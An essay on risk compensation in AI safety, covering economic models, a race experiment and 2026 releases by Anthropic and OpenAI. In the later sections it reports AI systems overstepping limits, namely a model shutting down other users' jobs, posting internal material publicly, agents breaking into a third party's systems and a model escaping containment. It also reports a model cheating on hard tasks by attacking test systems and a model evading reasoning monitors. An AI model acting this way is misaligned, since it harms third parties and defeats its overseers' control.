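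The loss depends on how far the limit rises. At a limit of 7.5, the developer would use up the whole safety gain. At 9 or above, survival would be 0.41, lower than if nobody had invented the method.

In this example, the developer expands deployment only because the model became both safer and more useful. It would have stayed at 3 with the safety improvement alone, because there was nothing to gain from going further, or with the performance improvement alone, because going further was too dangerous. We therefore can't neatly divide the expansion into a part due to performance and a part due to safety.

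Suppose instead that a developer had safety to spare, with S already at 10 and a limit of 3. Better performance alone would take it to 6, and survival would fall from 0.74 to 0.55. This is the same drop as in the combined case, but it would be purely a capability externality, with no risk compensation.

The example also assumes that each unit of added capability is as dangerous as each unit the developer already had. This may be too pessimistic for some improvements, because C measures value to the developer. A chatbot that writes more clearly is worth more to its customers but isn't necessarily more able to cause a catastrophe. An improvement that lets a company give the model control of its computer systems could make it more able to cause one.

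### Misjudged safety and slow responses

If the developer misjudges the risk, the offset can be larger or smaller. Trammell considers a developer that always believes its systems have had twice as much safety work as they have, and so chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival is only 0.22 at S = 2 and falls to 0.17 at S = 4. The developer's overconfidence lowers survival, but additional safety work still changes survival in the same direction as before.

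Misjudging the improvement itself has a different effect. A developer keeps more of the safety the more it underestimates the improvement. Suppose a developer correctly believes that S is 2, and a new method then raises it to 4. If the developer thinks S has risen to 8, it chooses C = 7 and survival falls to 0.17. If it thinks S has risen only to 3, it chooses C = 2 and survival stays at 0.61. If it thinks S has risen to 2.5, survival rises to 0.69, which is roughly half the gain it would have had if it had left C unchanged.

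Developers seem more likely to overrate alignment methods that raise performance, because the benefits show in every ordinary conversation, while any effect on misuse is hard to see.

How much of a safety gain remains also depends on timing. If a developer chooses its system's capability before outside researchers make the system safer, the whole gain remains because the developer can't respond. If the researchers go first, the developer can respond fully. In practice, the order is a mixture of the two, and the risk is lower for a while because developers take time to notice that a system has become safer and more time to build the next one.

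The value of such a delay depends on the kind of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the hazard that builds up with each month a model is in use from the hazard that comes with each gain in capability. A delay helps with the first kind. Suppose C/S is a yearly hazard and safety work rises from 2 to 4 in the k = 1 case. The hazard falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while the developer is still at C = 1, then rises to 0.75 once the developer expands. That is 0.25 below the original level during the delay and 0.25 above it afterward. Two years at the expanded level would therefore cancel out the benefit of a two-year delay, unless someone had used the delay to find a better safeguard.

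Delays also make offsets hard to detect. A researcher whose safety paper came out last month will not have seen deployment speed up because of it, but as Trammell points out, that is weak evidence about the long run. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* describes a similar problem with the amount of safety work that companies and governments support. Warning signs lead to more effort, which leads to fewer warning signs and, after a while, to less effort. The paper compares this cycle to a delayed and jerky thermostat. It is closer to crowding out than to risk compensation, because safety work is what falls. In either case, anyone measuring soon after an improvement would overestimate its lasting benefit.

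### Are developers holding back at all?

The main objection to applying the model to AI came from a commenter on the post, who did not think safety concerns were keeping companies well below their performance limits, a condition the commenter called "meaningful restraint". AI companies might proceed at almost full speed until they reached either disaster or success. If so, they are already on the rising side of the U, they have no restraint to give up in response to a safety gain, and safety work is straightforwardly good.

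Trammell largely agreed about the present. He said it was not obvious whether risk compensation was a big deal for AI, and in his post, he gave the performance limit and the delay as reasons to expect that offsets are usually only partial. But he thought there was a good chance that companies would become more restrained. In May 2024 he judged that even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns gave companies little reason to stop short of their performance limits. They would have a much stronger reason if a system offered something close to utopia if it worked and a serious chance of catastrophe if it didn't. Companies would then stay far below the limit, and each improvement in safety could lead them to add a great deal of capability.

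*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives this some support by modelling a related problem, in which firms use AI and can suffer cyberattacks through it. Wider deployment gives attackers more targets and raises the cost of defence. The best level of deployment is therefore below the most productive one, and the gap grows as the AI becomes more capable and as the potential losses from a breach increase. Trammell's reply depends on this pattern. But the result is theoretical, and it describes firms protecting themselves from their own losses. A developer may care less about a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Finding out how much AI companies have actually held back would require examining their past releases.

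The commenter also argued that even if developers generally hold back, the greatest danger may come from the one that thinks the risk is small and presses ahead. Agreement about the level of risk would make this less likely, and much technical safety work helps build that agreement by showing how dangerous systems are with and without particular safeguards. Trammell welcomed this point, since research that informs developers about risk is different from research that only raises S. But the argument doesn't apply much to RLHF, which makes a model behave better without showing how dangerous it still is.

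The objection is also weaker for methods that raise performance, because it assumes that the limit stays fixed while safety improves. In the example above, the developer with S = 4 and a limit of 3 was already deploying as much as it would if safety were no concern, yet it still lost most of the safety gain.

### When using up a safety gain is a benefit

An offset measures lost safety, which isn't the same as lost welfare. When Peltzman first presented his results on car safety rules at a workshop, Henderson argued that being able to drive more "intensely" is itself a benefit, if only because it saves time. Peltzman didn't need to count that benefit, because he was asking whether the rules had achieved their stated goal.

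Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, give a numerical example. A person has a 20% chance of catching a disease that would take away 10 years of healthy life, so the expected loss from the disease is 2 years. The burden of taking precautions is equivalent to losing another 5 years, which brings the total loss to 7. A better treatment then reduces the harm from the disease to 9 years. This would save 0.2 years if the person's behaviour stayed the same. Instead, the person takes fewer precautions, and the chance of catching the disease rises to 30%. This adds 0.9 years to the expected loss from the disease, which is now 2.7 years, so the change in behaviour offsets 450% of the treatment's benefit. But the burden of precautions falls to 4.05 years, so the total loss is only 6.75. The person is better off by 0.25 years, which is more than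 the treatment would have saved without any change in behaviour.

Hoy and Polborn prove that a safety improvement leaves people at least as well off when their choices affect nobody else. People could always carry on as before, so they change their behavior only if doing so is at least as good for them. But when one person's carelessness also endangers others, such an improvement can make everybody worse off.

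Trammell's developer is in the first position. When S rises from 2 to 4 with k = 1, survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47, but the developer's expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89. The same change lowers the expected payoff from 6.67 to 6.14 for someone who has no say in the decision and shares all the benefits of AI, but values life without it at 10 instead of 1.

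## What rivals and harm to outsiders add

Trammell's lone developer takes an extra risk only when it expects a worthwhile benefit in return. Competing developers may take the extra risk and get no such benefit. If two companies both respond to a safety gain by building something more powerful, neither gets ahead of the other, but both run a higher risk than they needed to. People outside the race share that risk without having chosen it.

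### How competition uses up a safety gain

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this problem with the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation turned into a web app in 2022. The model starts from a curve showing the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and will earn more if nothing goes wrong.

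A safety discovery shifts the whole curve. A company could build the same system as before at lower risk, or it could move along the new curve, giving up some of the added safety for more performance. Its rivals have the same choice, and if they take the extra performance and it doesn't, it will probably lose to them.

A small example shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose two companies compete for one prize, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. A disaster at either company destroys the prize for both. If their performance levels are p₁ and p₂, and S is again the amount of safety work, the first company's expected payoff is

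p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × exp(−(p₁ + p₂)/S)

The company does best when 1/p₁ − 1/(p₁ + p₂) = 1/S. The companies are identical, so both choose p = S/2. In the table, each company's performance also has a limit of 2.

| Safety work, S | Performance of each company | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.78 |

When S doubles from 2 to 4, both companies double their performance and the offset is 100%. Neither gains, because each still has an even chance of winning the prize. If both had kept their performance at 1, the chance of avoiding disaster would have risen to 0.61. A company without a rival would have taken almost no risk, since even the weakest system would have won.

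Once the companies reach their limit, further safety gains last, as they do for a single developer. Modeling Cooperation concluded that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the limit. But the model assumes a fixed limit. If the discovery that took S from 4 to 8 also raised the limit from 2 to 4, the chance of avoiding disaster would be back at 0.37. Modeling Cooperation acknowledged that the model leaves out such changes to the limit, and expected them to cause some risk compensation, though probably less than among companies far below their limit.

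Competition never pushes the offset above 100% in this example. It can in the full model, but only if the discovery improves safety at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation called both assumptions quite restrictive and thought a rise in risk highly unlikely in practice. Trammell's single-developer model also assumes that safety work helps at every level of capability, which is a reason to be cautious about its offsets above 100%.

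### States that can afford to wait

Safety improvements backfire more readily in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where Stafford and colleagues let competitors delay deploying a technology until they understand it better. Two states are racing to deploy something like an AI weapon. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each round. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely.

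A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call e the enmity between the states. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, but only slightly if they are bitter enemies.

In one example, e is 0.3, one state starts ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. What the states do depends on how dangerous the most powerful version is:

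| Disaster risk of the most powerful version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. |
| About 17% to 20% | The laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version. |
| Below about 17% | Both deploy the most powerful version throughout. |

If researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 19%, the chance that the race ends in disaster goes up, because the states abandon some of their caution. Below 17% they have no caution left to abandon, so any further reduction also lowers the chance of disaster. These results are best cases, because where the states' incentives allowed several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues used the least dangerous one.

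Greater enmity between rivals never makes the race safer, but it does make safety research more reliable at reducing risk. Bitter enemies will deploy even a very dangerous technology, so making it safer does not change their decision. States on better terms hold back more, so safety improvements can make them less cautious. Stafford and colleagues gave the example of fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers had refrained from fielding for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. Partial improvements could persuade governments that these weapons were safe enough to field while the remaining risk was still large.

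Competition can produce the same results even when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. States sometimes accept heavy losses of their own for speed. Stafford and colleagues note that accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War as the US military moved quickly from biplanes to jets.

They also found that the state in second place can be the more dangerous one. Because it knows less, it can match the weaker version of its rival's technology only by deploying its own best version, at greater risk. It will take that risk if enmity is high and its technology has a fair chance of working. In that case, the race becomes safer if the second-place state catches up.

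### What people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players shared the prize.

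A winning or tied player who had made unsafe choices could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose the unsafe option in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Comparing the groups is a simple test of risk compensation, which would lead players with a lower maximum to play unsafe more often. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, a comparison they had planned in advance. They added the 10% group later. Its players appeared to choose the unsafe option more often, but from the second round onward the difference was not statistically significant. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict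 their choices either.

The finding about falling behind came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. When the players were level and a player had just played safe, the odds of that player making an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence that position in the race mattered was weaker. If both players had just played safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another version, which left out the player's first move, the reduction was about 21% and not significant at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.113).

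Even that result depends on the previous round. If the player had just chosen the unsafe option and the opponent the safe one, the estimated effect reverses, and players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* therefore overstates the data. The evidence that players copied each other's risks is better, although Fernández Domingos and Han caution that it does not establish cause. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

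### Safe enough for the developer but not for everyone else

Players in the experiment could harm only themselves, but an AI developer can also harm people who have no part in its decision. A safety gain can then backfire even without a rival. This harm to outsiders creates the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues described.

Suppose releasing a system would earn a company $10 million and bring its customers another $10 million in benefits. An accident would cost the company $50 million and everyone else $450 million. The company counts only its own gains and losses.

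| Chance of an accident | Company's expected gain from release | Does it release? | Society's expected gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$5 million | No | −$130 million |
| 10% | $5 million | Yes | −$30 million |
| 2% | $9 million | Yes | $10 million |

The company will release the system if the chance of an accident is below 20%, but society benefits from the release only if the chance is below 4%. Reducing the chance from 30% to 10% therefore leaves society $30 million worse off, because the company releases a system it would otherwise have withheld. Reducing it from 30% to 2% leaves society $10 million better off.

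Competition widens the valley, the range of accident risks that the company will accept but society should not. If the company would also lose $5 million by letting a rival release first, it will accept any risk below 30%. A method that makes the product more useful also widens the valley. If the benefits to the company and its customers both double, society can accept a risk of up to 8%, but the company will accept up to 40%. The company would then release the system at a 30% risk even if the method had not made it any safer.

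The company in this example knows the risk exactly. Guest and colleagues treat misjudged risk as a separate problem, which they call a "false sense of security". Alignment work leads people to believe that the danger is low, so they skip precautions. If the true chance of an accident is 25% and the company believes it is 15%, it will release a system that it should have held back for its own sake. Telling the company the truth would prevent that release. At 10%, the company would release the system even if it knew the true risk, because its interests differ from everyone else's.

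People outside the company may also relax. For example, a government that thinks a system is well aligned may see no need to license such systems. Guest and colleagues roughly ranked four ways in which alignment work could do harm, and expected a false sense of security to cause more trouble than the dangerous valley. They were confident that developers and governments could reduce all four problems enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall.

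### The doomed rock climber

In all of these cases, someone responds to a safety gain by taking a risk they would otherwise have avoided. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, describes a way for safety measures to backfire without any such response. In its comparison with climbing chalk, the climber is certain to fall and is only four feet up when she asks for the chalk, so it would be kinder to refuse. The argument about AI has four premises:

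1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (For AI, this means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt the safety measure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Only the first premise requires certainty. The second and third have to hold only in expectation, so the argument still works if a stronger system sometimes does less damage.

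The first reply, which *AI Safety* calls optimism, is that safety may improve faster than danger grows, so that the failure never happens. How much faster safety must improve depends on how steeply the damage rises. Suppose AI's first failure would kill 10,000 people without a safety measure, while with the measure a failure could only happen later but would kill a million. The measure would have to prevent the later failure more than 99% of the time to save lives on average. If the later failure would kill only 20,000, the measure would have to prevent it more than 50% of the time.

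*AI Safety* doubts that safety can keep up with AI's power. Every safety measure relies on fallible people and equipment. Safety also requires precision, while a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Using AI to improve safety might keep safety and power in balance on average, but one bad period could still allow a disaster. These are good reasons to think some failure is likely over a long enough time, but they don't show that it is certain.

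Another reply is mitigation, reducing the damage when a failure happens, like putting a net under the climber. *AI Safety* answers that nets can fail too, and that some damage, such as death, is irreversible. If mitigation also makes the timing of failures more variable, the extra harm from later failures could outweigh the harm avoided in earlier ones. But the paper concedes that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber could use them to climb and grab them as she fell. The argument therefore doesn't apply to measures that both prevent failures and limit the damage.

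The most damaging objection to the argument is holism, the view that we should look beyond the first failure. In an example from *AI Safety*, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much worse, because the town is now hit first, but it still saves 2,000 lives. *AI Safety* responds that losing the village might have led the town to protect itself, and that AI that seems safe may attract funding and so bring the final disaster closer. It accepts that the overall effect is then complicated, which is a much weaker conclusion than the original one that the safety measure does harm.

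Holists can also point to the benefits AI would bring before it failed. *AI Safety* considers this too speculative to rely on. Yet it uses similar reasoning to exempt aviation, where safety checks may have led to larger planes and deadlier crashes, but the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the harm. The two cases differ mainly in how sure we are of the benefits.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter admitted that the argument applied to alignment methods they had proposed, but added that people seemed to be rushing ahead without any promising method. Another objected that the main safety measure people were calling for was a pause in AI development, which would be more likely to hold developers back than to help them build more capable systems.

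Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein have made a related argument that preventing small AI accidents may make a ban on dangerous research less likely. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubted that it could be right to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. They also pointed out that companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, and that a dangerous system might give no warning because it appeared well behaved until it was too powerful to stop. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they did not support causing or allowing accidents, only making good use of any that happened.

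*Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025) challenged Cappelen and colleagues' argument that very powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. They replied that they had only given reasons to think alignment is less likely to succeed, and had not claimed to prove that it would fail. The rock-climber argument requires a stronger claim because it assumes that alignment fails, although that failure could be much smaller than the destruction of humanity.

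The difference between the rock-climber argument and risk compensation matters most for a developer at its performance limit. Such a developer keeps the whole safety gain in the tradeoff model, but in the rock-climber argument the gain still does harm if AI keeps getting more powerful while the measure postpones the first failure. This harm doesn't depend on a change in behavior, since the climber was always going to climb as high as she could.

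### When only careful developers adopt a method

Another argument, from 2026, reaches a pessimistic conclusion about safety research without assuming that anyone becomes bolder. If governments don't require safety measures, only careful developers will adopt the costly ones, and they will fall behind. The gap then grows because investors prefer the leaders and the leaders have better AI to help them build the next system, until the least careful developers have the most powerful AI.

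Suppose a careful and a careless developer each have half the market. The careful developer's product has a 2% chance of causing harm per use, and the careless developer's has a 10% chance, so the average is 6%. A new safety measure halves the careful developer's figure to 1%, but puts it at such a disadvantage that its market share falls to 30%. The average rises to 7.3%, although neither product has become more dangerous. The loss of market share is the least certain step, since customers may also avoid a product they don't trust.

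A method that raises performance should largely escape this problem, because even a careless developer has a reason to adopt it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance. In their model, safety is proportional to p^(−θ), where p is performance and θ measures the size of the safety tax. If θ is 0.5, a developer that doubles its performance without spending more on safety becomes 29% less safe. If θ is −0.5, it becomes 41% safer. (Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster.)

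When the tax was small or negative, developers stayed very safe even when evenly matched. With a large tax, evenly matched developers cut corners on safety to get ahead. Jensen and colleagues thought a significant tax was probably more likely, but gave self-driving cars as a possible exception, because few customers would buy one that was not both safe and capable.

The escape covers only the part of a method that leaves the developer using it no worse off. A careless developer could train its model only to be helpful, leaving careful developers with the sole burden of training theirs to refuse dangerous requests. All developers would adopt the helpfulness training, and the higher performance limit it brings would give all of them more room to expand.

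## How developers and users have responded to better-behaved models

A safety gain can make a company less cautious only if the company was already cautious, and the commenter who challenged Trammell's model doubted that AI companies were. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back powerful models, later released equally powerful ones, and published long explanations of these decisions. Because the companies wrote the explanations themselves, they are better evidence of the companies' reasoning than of the remaining risk.

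### What a release has to show

AI companies often release more powerful models, and competition and profit are enough to explain most of those releases. A release is evidence of risk compensation only if:

1. the safety gain was one of the reasons for it;
2. the company would otherwise have held the system back or restricted its use; and
3. the remaining risk is higher than it was just before the release, with the safety gain already in place.

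It is easy to measure risk compensation from the wrong baseline. Suppose a company's products carry 10 units of risk and a new safeguard cuts this to 4. If the company then releases a riskier product and the total rises to 7, it has lost half the safety gain. Comparing 7 with the original 10 would miss this loss, because it shows only that the products are safer than they were before the safeguard.

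A sensible release policy is also easy to mistake for risk compensation. Suppose a company promises to withhold any system with more than a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident. It has a system at 5%, builds a safeguard that lowers the chance to 0.8%, and releases the system. The company released the system because of the safeguard, and the release adds some risk, since nobody was using the system before. But the policy was meant to allow such releases, and the company stayed within the amount of risk it had said in advance it would accept.

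A company can also keep such a promise and still compensate. If a later improvement halves the risk to 0.4% and the company responds by doubling the system's use, the risk returns to 0.8%, a 100% offset. The policy limits compensation but doesn't prevent it. The limit fails if the company raises the permitted level when a safeguard falls short, or applies the level to each system separately while the number of systems grows.

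### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company on February 24, 2026. It first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment because it worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never done such a review before an internal launch. In April, it gave a small number of partners access and published a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what risks it found.

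Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners, who were to use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. It withheld the model from everyone else because of what people might do with it. Mythos Preview could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them on its own. In one outside test, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would have taken an expert more than 10 hours. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction.

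In the system card, Anthropic also assessed what the model might do on its own initiative. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to the most dangerous parts.

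It would be risk compensation if the clients chose harder climbs because the guide was careful. In the comparison, they choose them because the guide is skilled, and skill stands for capability. An equally skilled but careless guide might attract the same clients, so this is not quite risk compensation.

The comparison also assumes that the people at risk have agreed to the climb. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that the public is more like passengers on a plane whose engine is AI. Unlike a client who can turn down a dangerous climb, people outside an AI company have little say in how it uses its models.

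Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed how likely its new model was to attempt something harmful of its own accord, and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite the company's monitoring and security. It left out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic's monitoring had improved since its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the new model was better aligned. But it was also much more capable, and people let it work more autonomously than any model before it. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

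So risk rose despite two safety improvements. Whether risk compensation contributed depends on why people gave the model more autonomy, which the system card partly explains. It describes the model as unprecedentedly reliable and aligned in testing and early use, and says Anthropic had "accordingly" come to use it broadly, often with more access to tools and systems and less frequent human involvement than it had allowed earlier models. Anthropic also waited for a good result from the alignment review before giving its staff wide access, which likewise suggests that the model's better behavior led to wider use.

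This is the closest match to the hypothesis in either company's record. Anthropic became bolder partly because the model seemed safer, and by its own assessment it ended up with more risk. But we can't calculate how much of the safety gain was offset by bolder use, because Anthropic attributed the higher risk mainly to the model's greater capability and the new uses this made possible. To isolate the effect of bolder use, we would need to know how risky Mythos Preview would have been under the closer supervision that Anthropic gave earlier models. The risk ratings are also verbal ("very low" and "very low, but higher"), so we can't use them to calculate the size of the change.

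Anthropic took some of the added risk by mistake, because it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests could not easily imitate long working sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour appeared. In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it also shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and changed its training in response. Guest and colleagues would call Anthropic's misjudgement a false sense of security, and better information would presumably have made the company more careful.

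Anthropic predicted that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would be even riskier, so safety measures would have to improve faster to keep risk low. It also thought its risk rating would hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. This is a more demanding claim than saying Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies, because a company could keep its added risk small by being about as careful as its rivals, even while the total risk grew.

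### Why Anthropic released a similar model nine weeks later

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a slightly more capable model, to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards removed, only to a small number of trusted partners. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

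Anthropic's stated reason for the timing fits the hypothesis closely. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The guardrails are mainly classifiers, separate programs that detect requests in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier detects such a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

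Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, make it possible to compare the four releases:

| Model | Release | Alignment in Anthropic's tests | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Best so far | Far above earlier models | Selected partners |
| Opus 4.8 | May | Similar to Mythos Preview | Well below Mythos Preview | The public |
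| Mythos 5 | June | Slightly behind Mythos Preview | At or above Mythos Preview | Selected partners |
| Fable 5 | June | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | About the same as Opus 4.8, because of the classifiers | The public |

Access to Anthropic's models depended on the danger of misuse rather than on how well aligned they were. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in the alignment tests, yet Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and released Opus 4.8. The model it released in June was slightly less well aligned than the one it had withheld in April. The danger of misuse had fallen because of the classifiers.

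The classifiers are also a poor example of a method that improves performance, because they make the product worse for anyone with a legitimate question in a blocked area. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biological questions that trigger them "sometimes comically" broad. But the classifiers allowed the company to sell its best model to the public. A safeguard can make many answers worse and still increase what a developer earns, so developers may have a commercial reason to adopt more kinds of safety measures than RLHF's record suggested.

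Fable 5 therefore meets two of the conditions for risk compensation. Better safeguards were a reason for the release, and Anthropic had withheld a similar model from the public when it lacked them. The evidence that risk rose is much weaker. In one cybersecurity test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, which was already public. It thought the safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

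The risk of the model causing harm on its own initiative also stayed at the same rating, very low but higher than before Mythos Preview. Public access added two possible routes to harm, because other AI developers and governments could now rely on the model for important work. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 did not significantly increase these risks compared with Opus 4.8. However, such a coarse rating could miss a small increase, and the company was assessing its own decision.

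On the available evidence, the release looks more like a conditional policy working than like risk compensation. That conclusion depends on the classifiers being about as effective as Anthropic believed. If they turned out to be much less effective, the company would have given the public a dangerous capability because it had overestimated a safety gain.

### OpenAI's release rule and its strongest model

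Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level in a dangerous field until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model at the next level, Critical, also needs such safeguards during development. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

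Under such a rule, any release of a High or Critical model is partly due to safeguards, since the company would otherwise have withheld it. The rule doesn't show whether risk went up, because "sufficiently minimized" describes an acceptable level of risk, which may be higher or lower than the risk from the company's existing products. The phrase sets no numerical limit, so leaders could also come to accept more risk without changing the rule.

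OpenAI first applied the Critical rating in September 2026, to a model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. It then judged the remaining risk low enough and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

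Astra behaved much better in tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of requests designed to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. Another test gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra drew roughly half as many warnings for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in simulations of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

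These figures allow a rough estimate of how much bolder use would have to become to cancel the gain. The share of forbidden requests that the model did not refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold reduction. Harm from this source would be about the same as before if people made five times as many such requests, or if each success did five times as much damage because Astra is more capable. The model's refusals are only one of several safeguards, however. The margin is smaller for misaligned behaviour, where twice as many coding tasks of the same kind would return the number of warnings to its earlier level.

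The coding simulation is also limited because it gave both models the same tasks. That is the right way to test whether a model behaves better, but if customers give Astra more difficult and sensitive work than they gave Sol, the halved number of warnings will overstate the improvement in practice.

OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. Its monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out while working, and Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. This makes the other safety results somewhat harder to trust, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break rules in ordinary use. It could also weaken one of Astra's safeguards, because OpenAI uses monitoring as extra protection whenever customers run the model with tools.

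It is therefore unclear whether Astra's release added risk. OpenAI published good evidence that the model was safer at a given task and more capable, but neither finding establishes the net effect. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy to put more weight on overall risk assessments and less on whether a model had crossed particular thresholds. This approach is more useful here because an overall assessment can show risk rising while alignment improves, as it did for Mythos Preview, whereas a threshold shows only whether the company may proceed.

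### What the pauses show about restraint

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times in 2026. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. A more serious incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into a third party's systems while taking a cybersecurity test.

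OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. During the pause, the company isolated its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large run that it had paused, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

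Another interruption followed within a month. On September 20, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before staff can use a research model and another before release.

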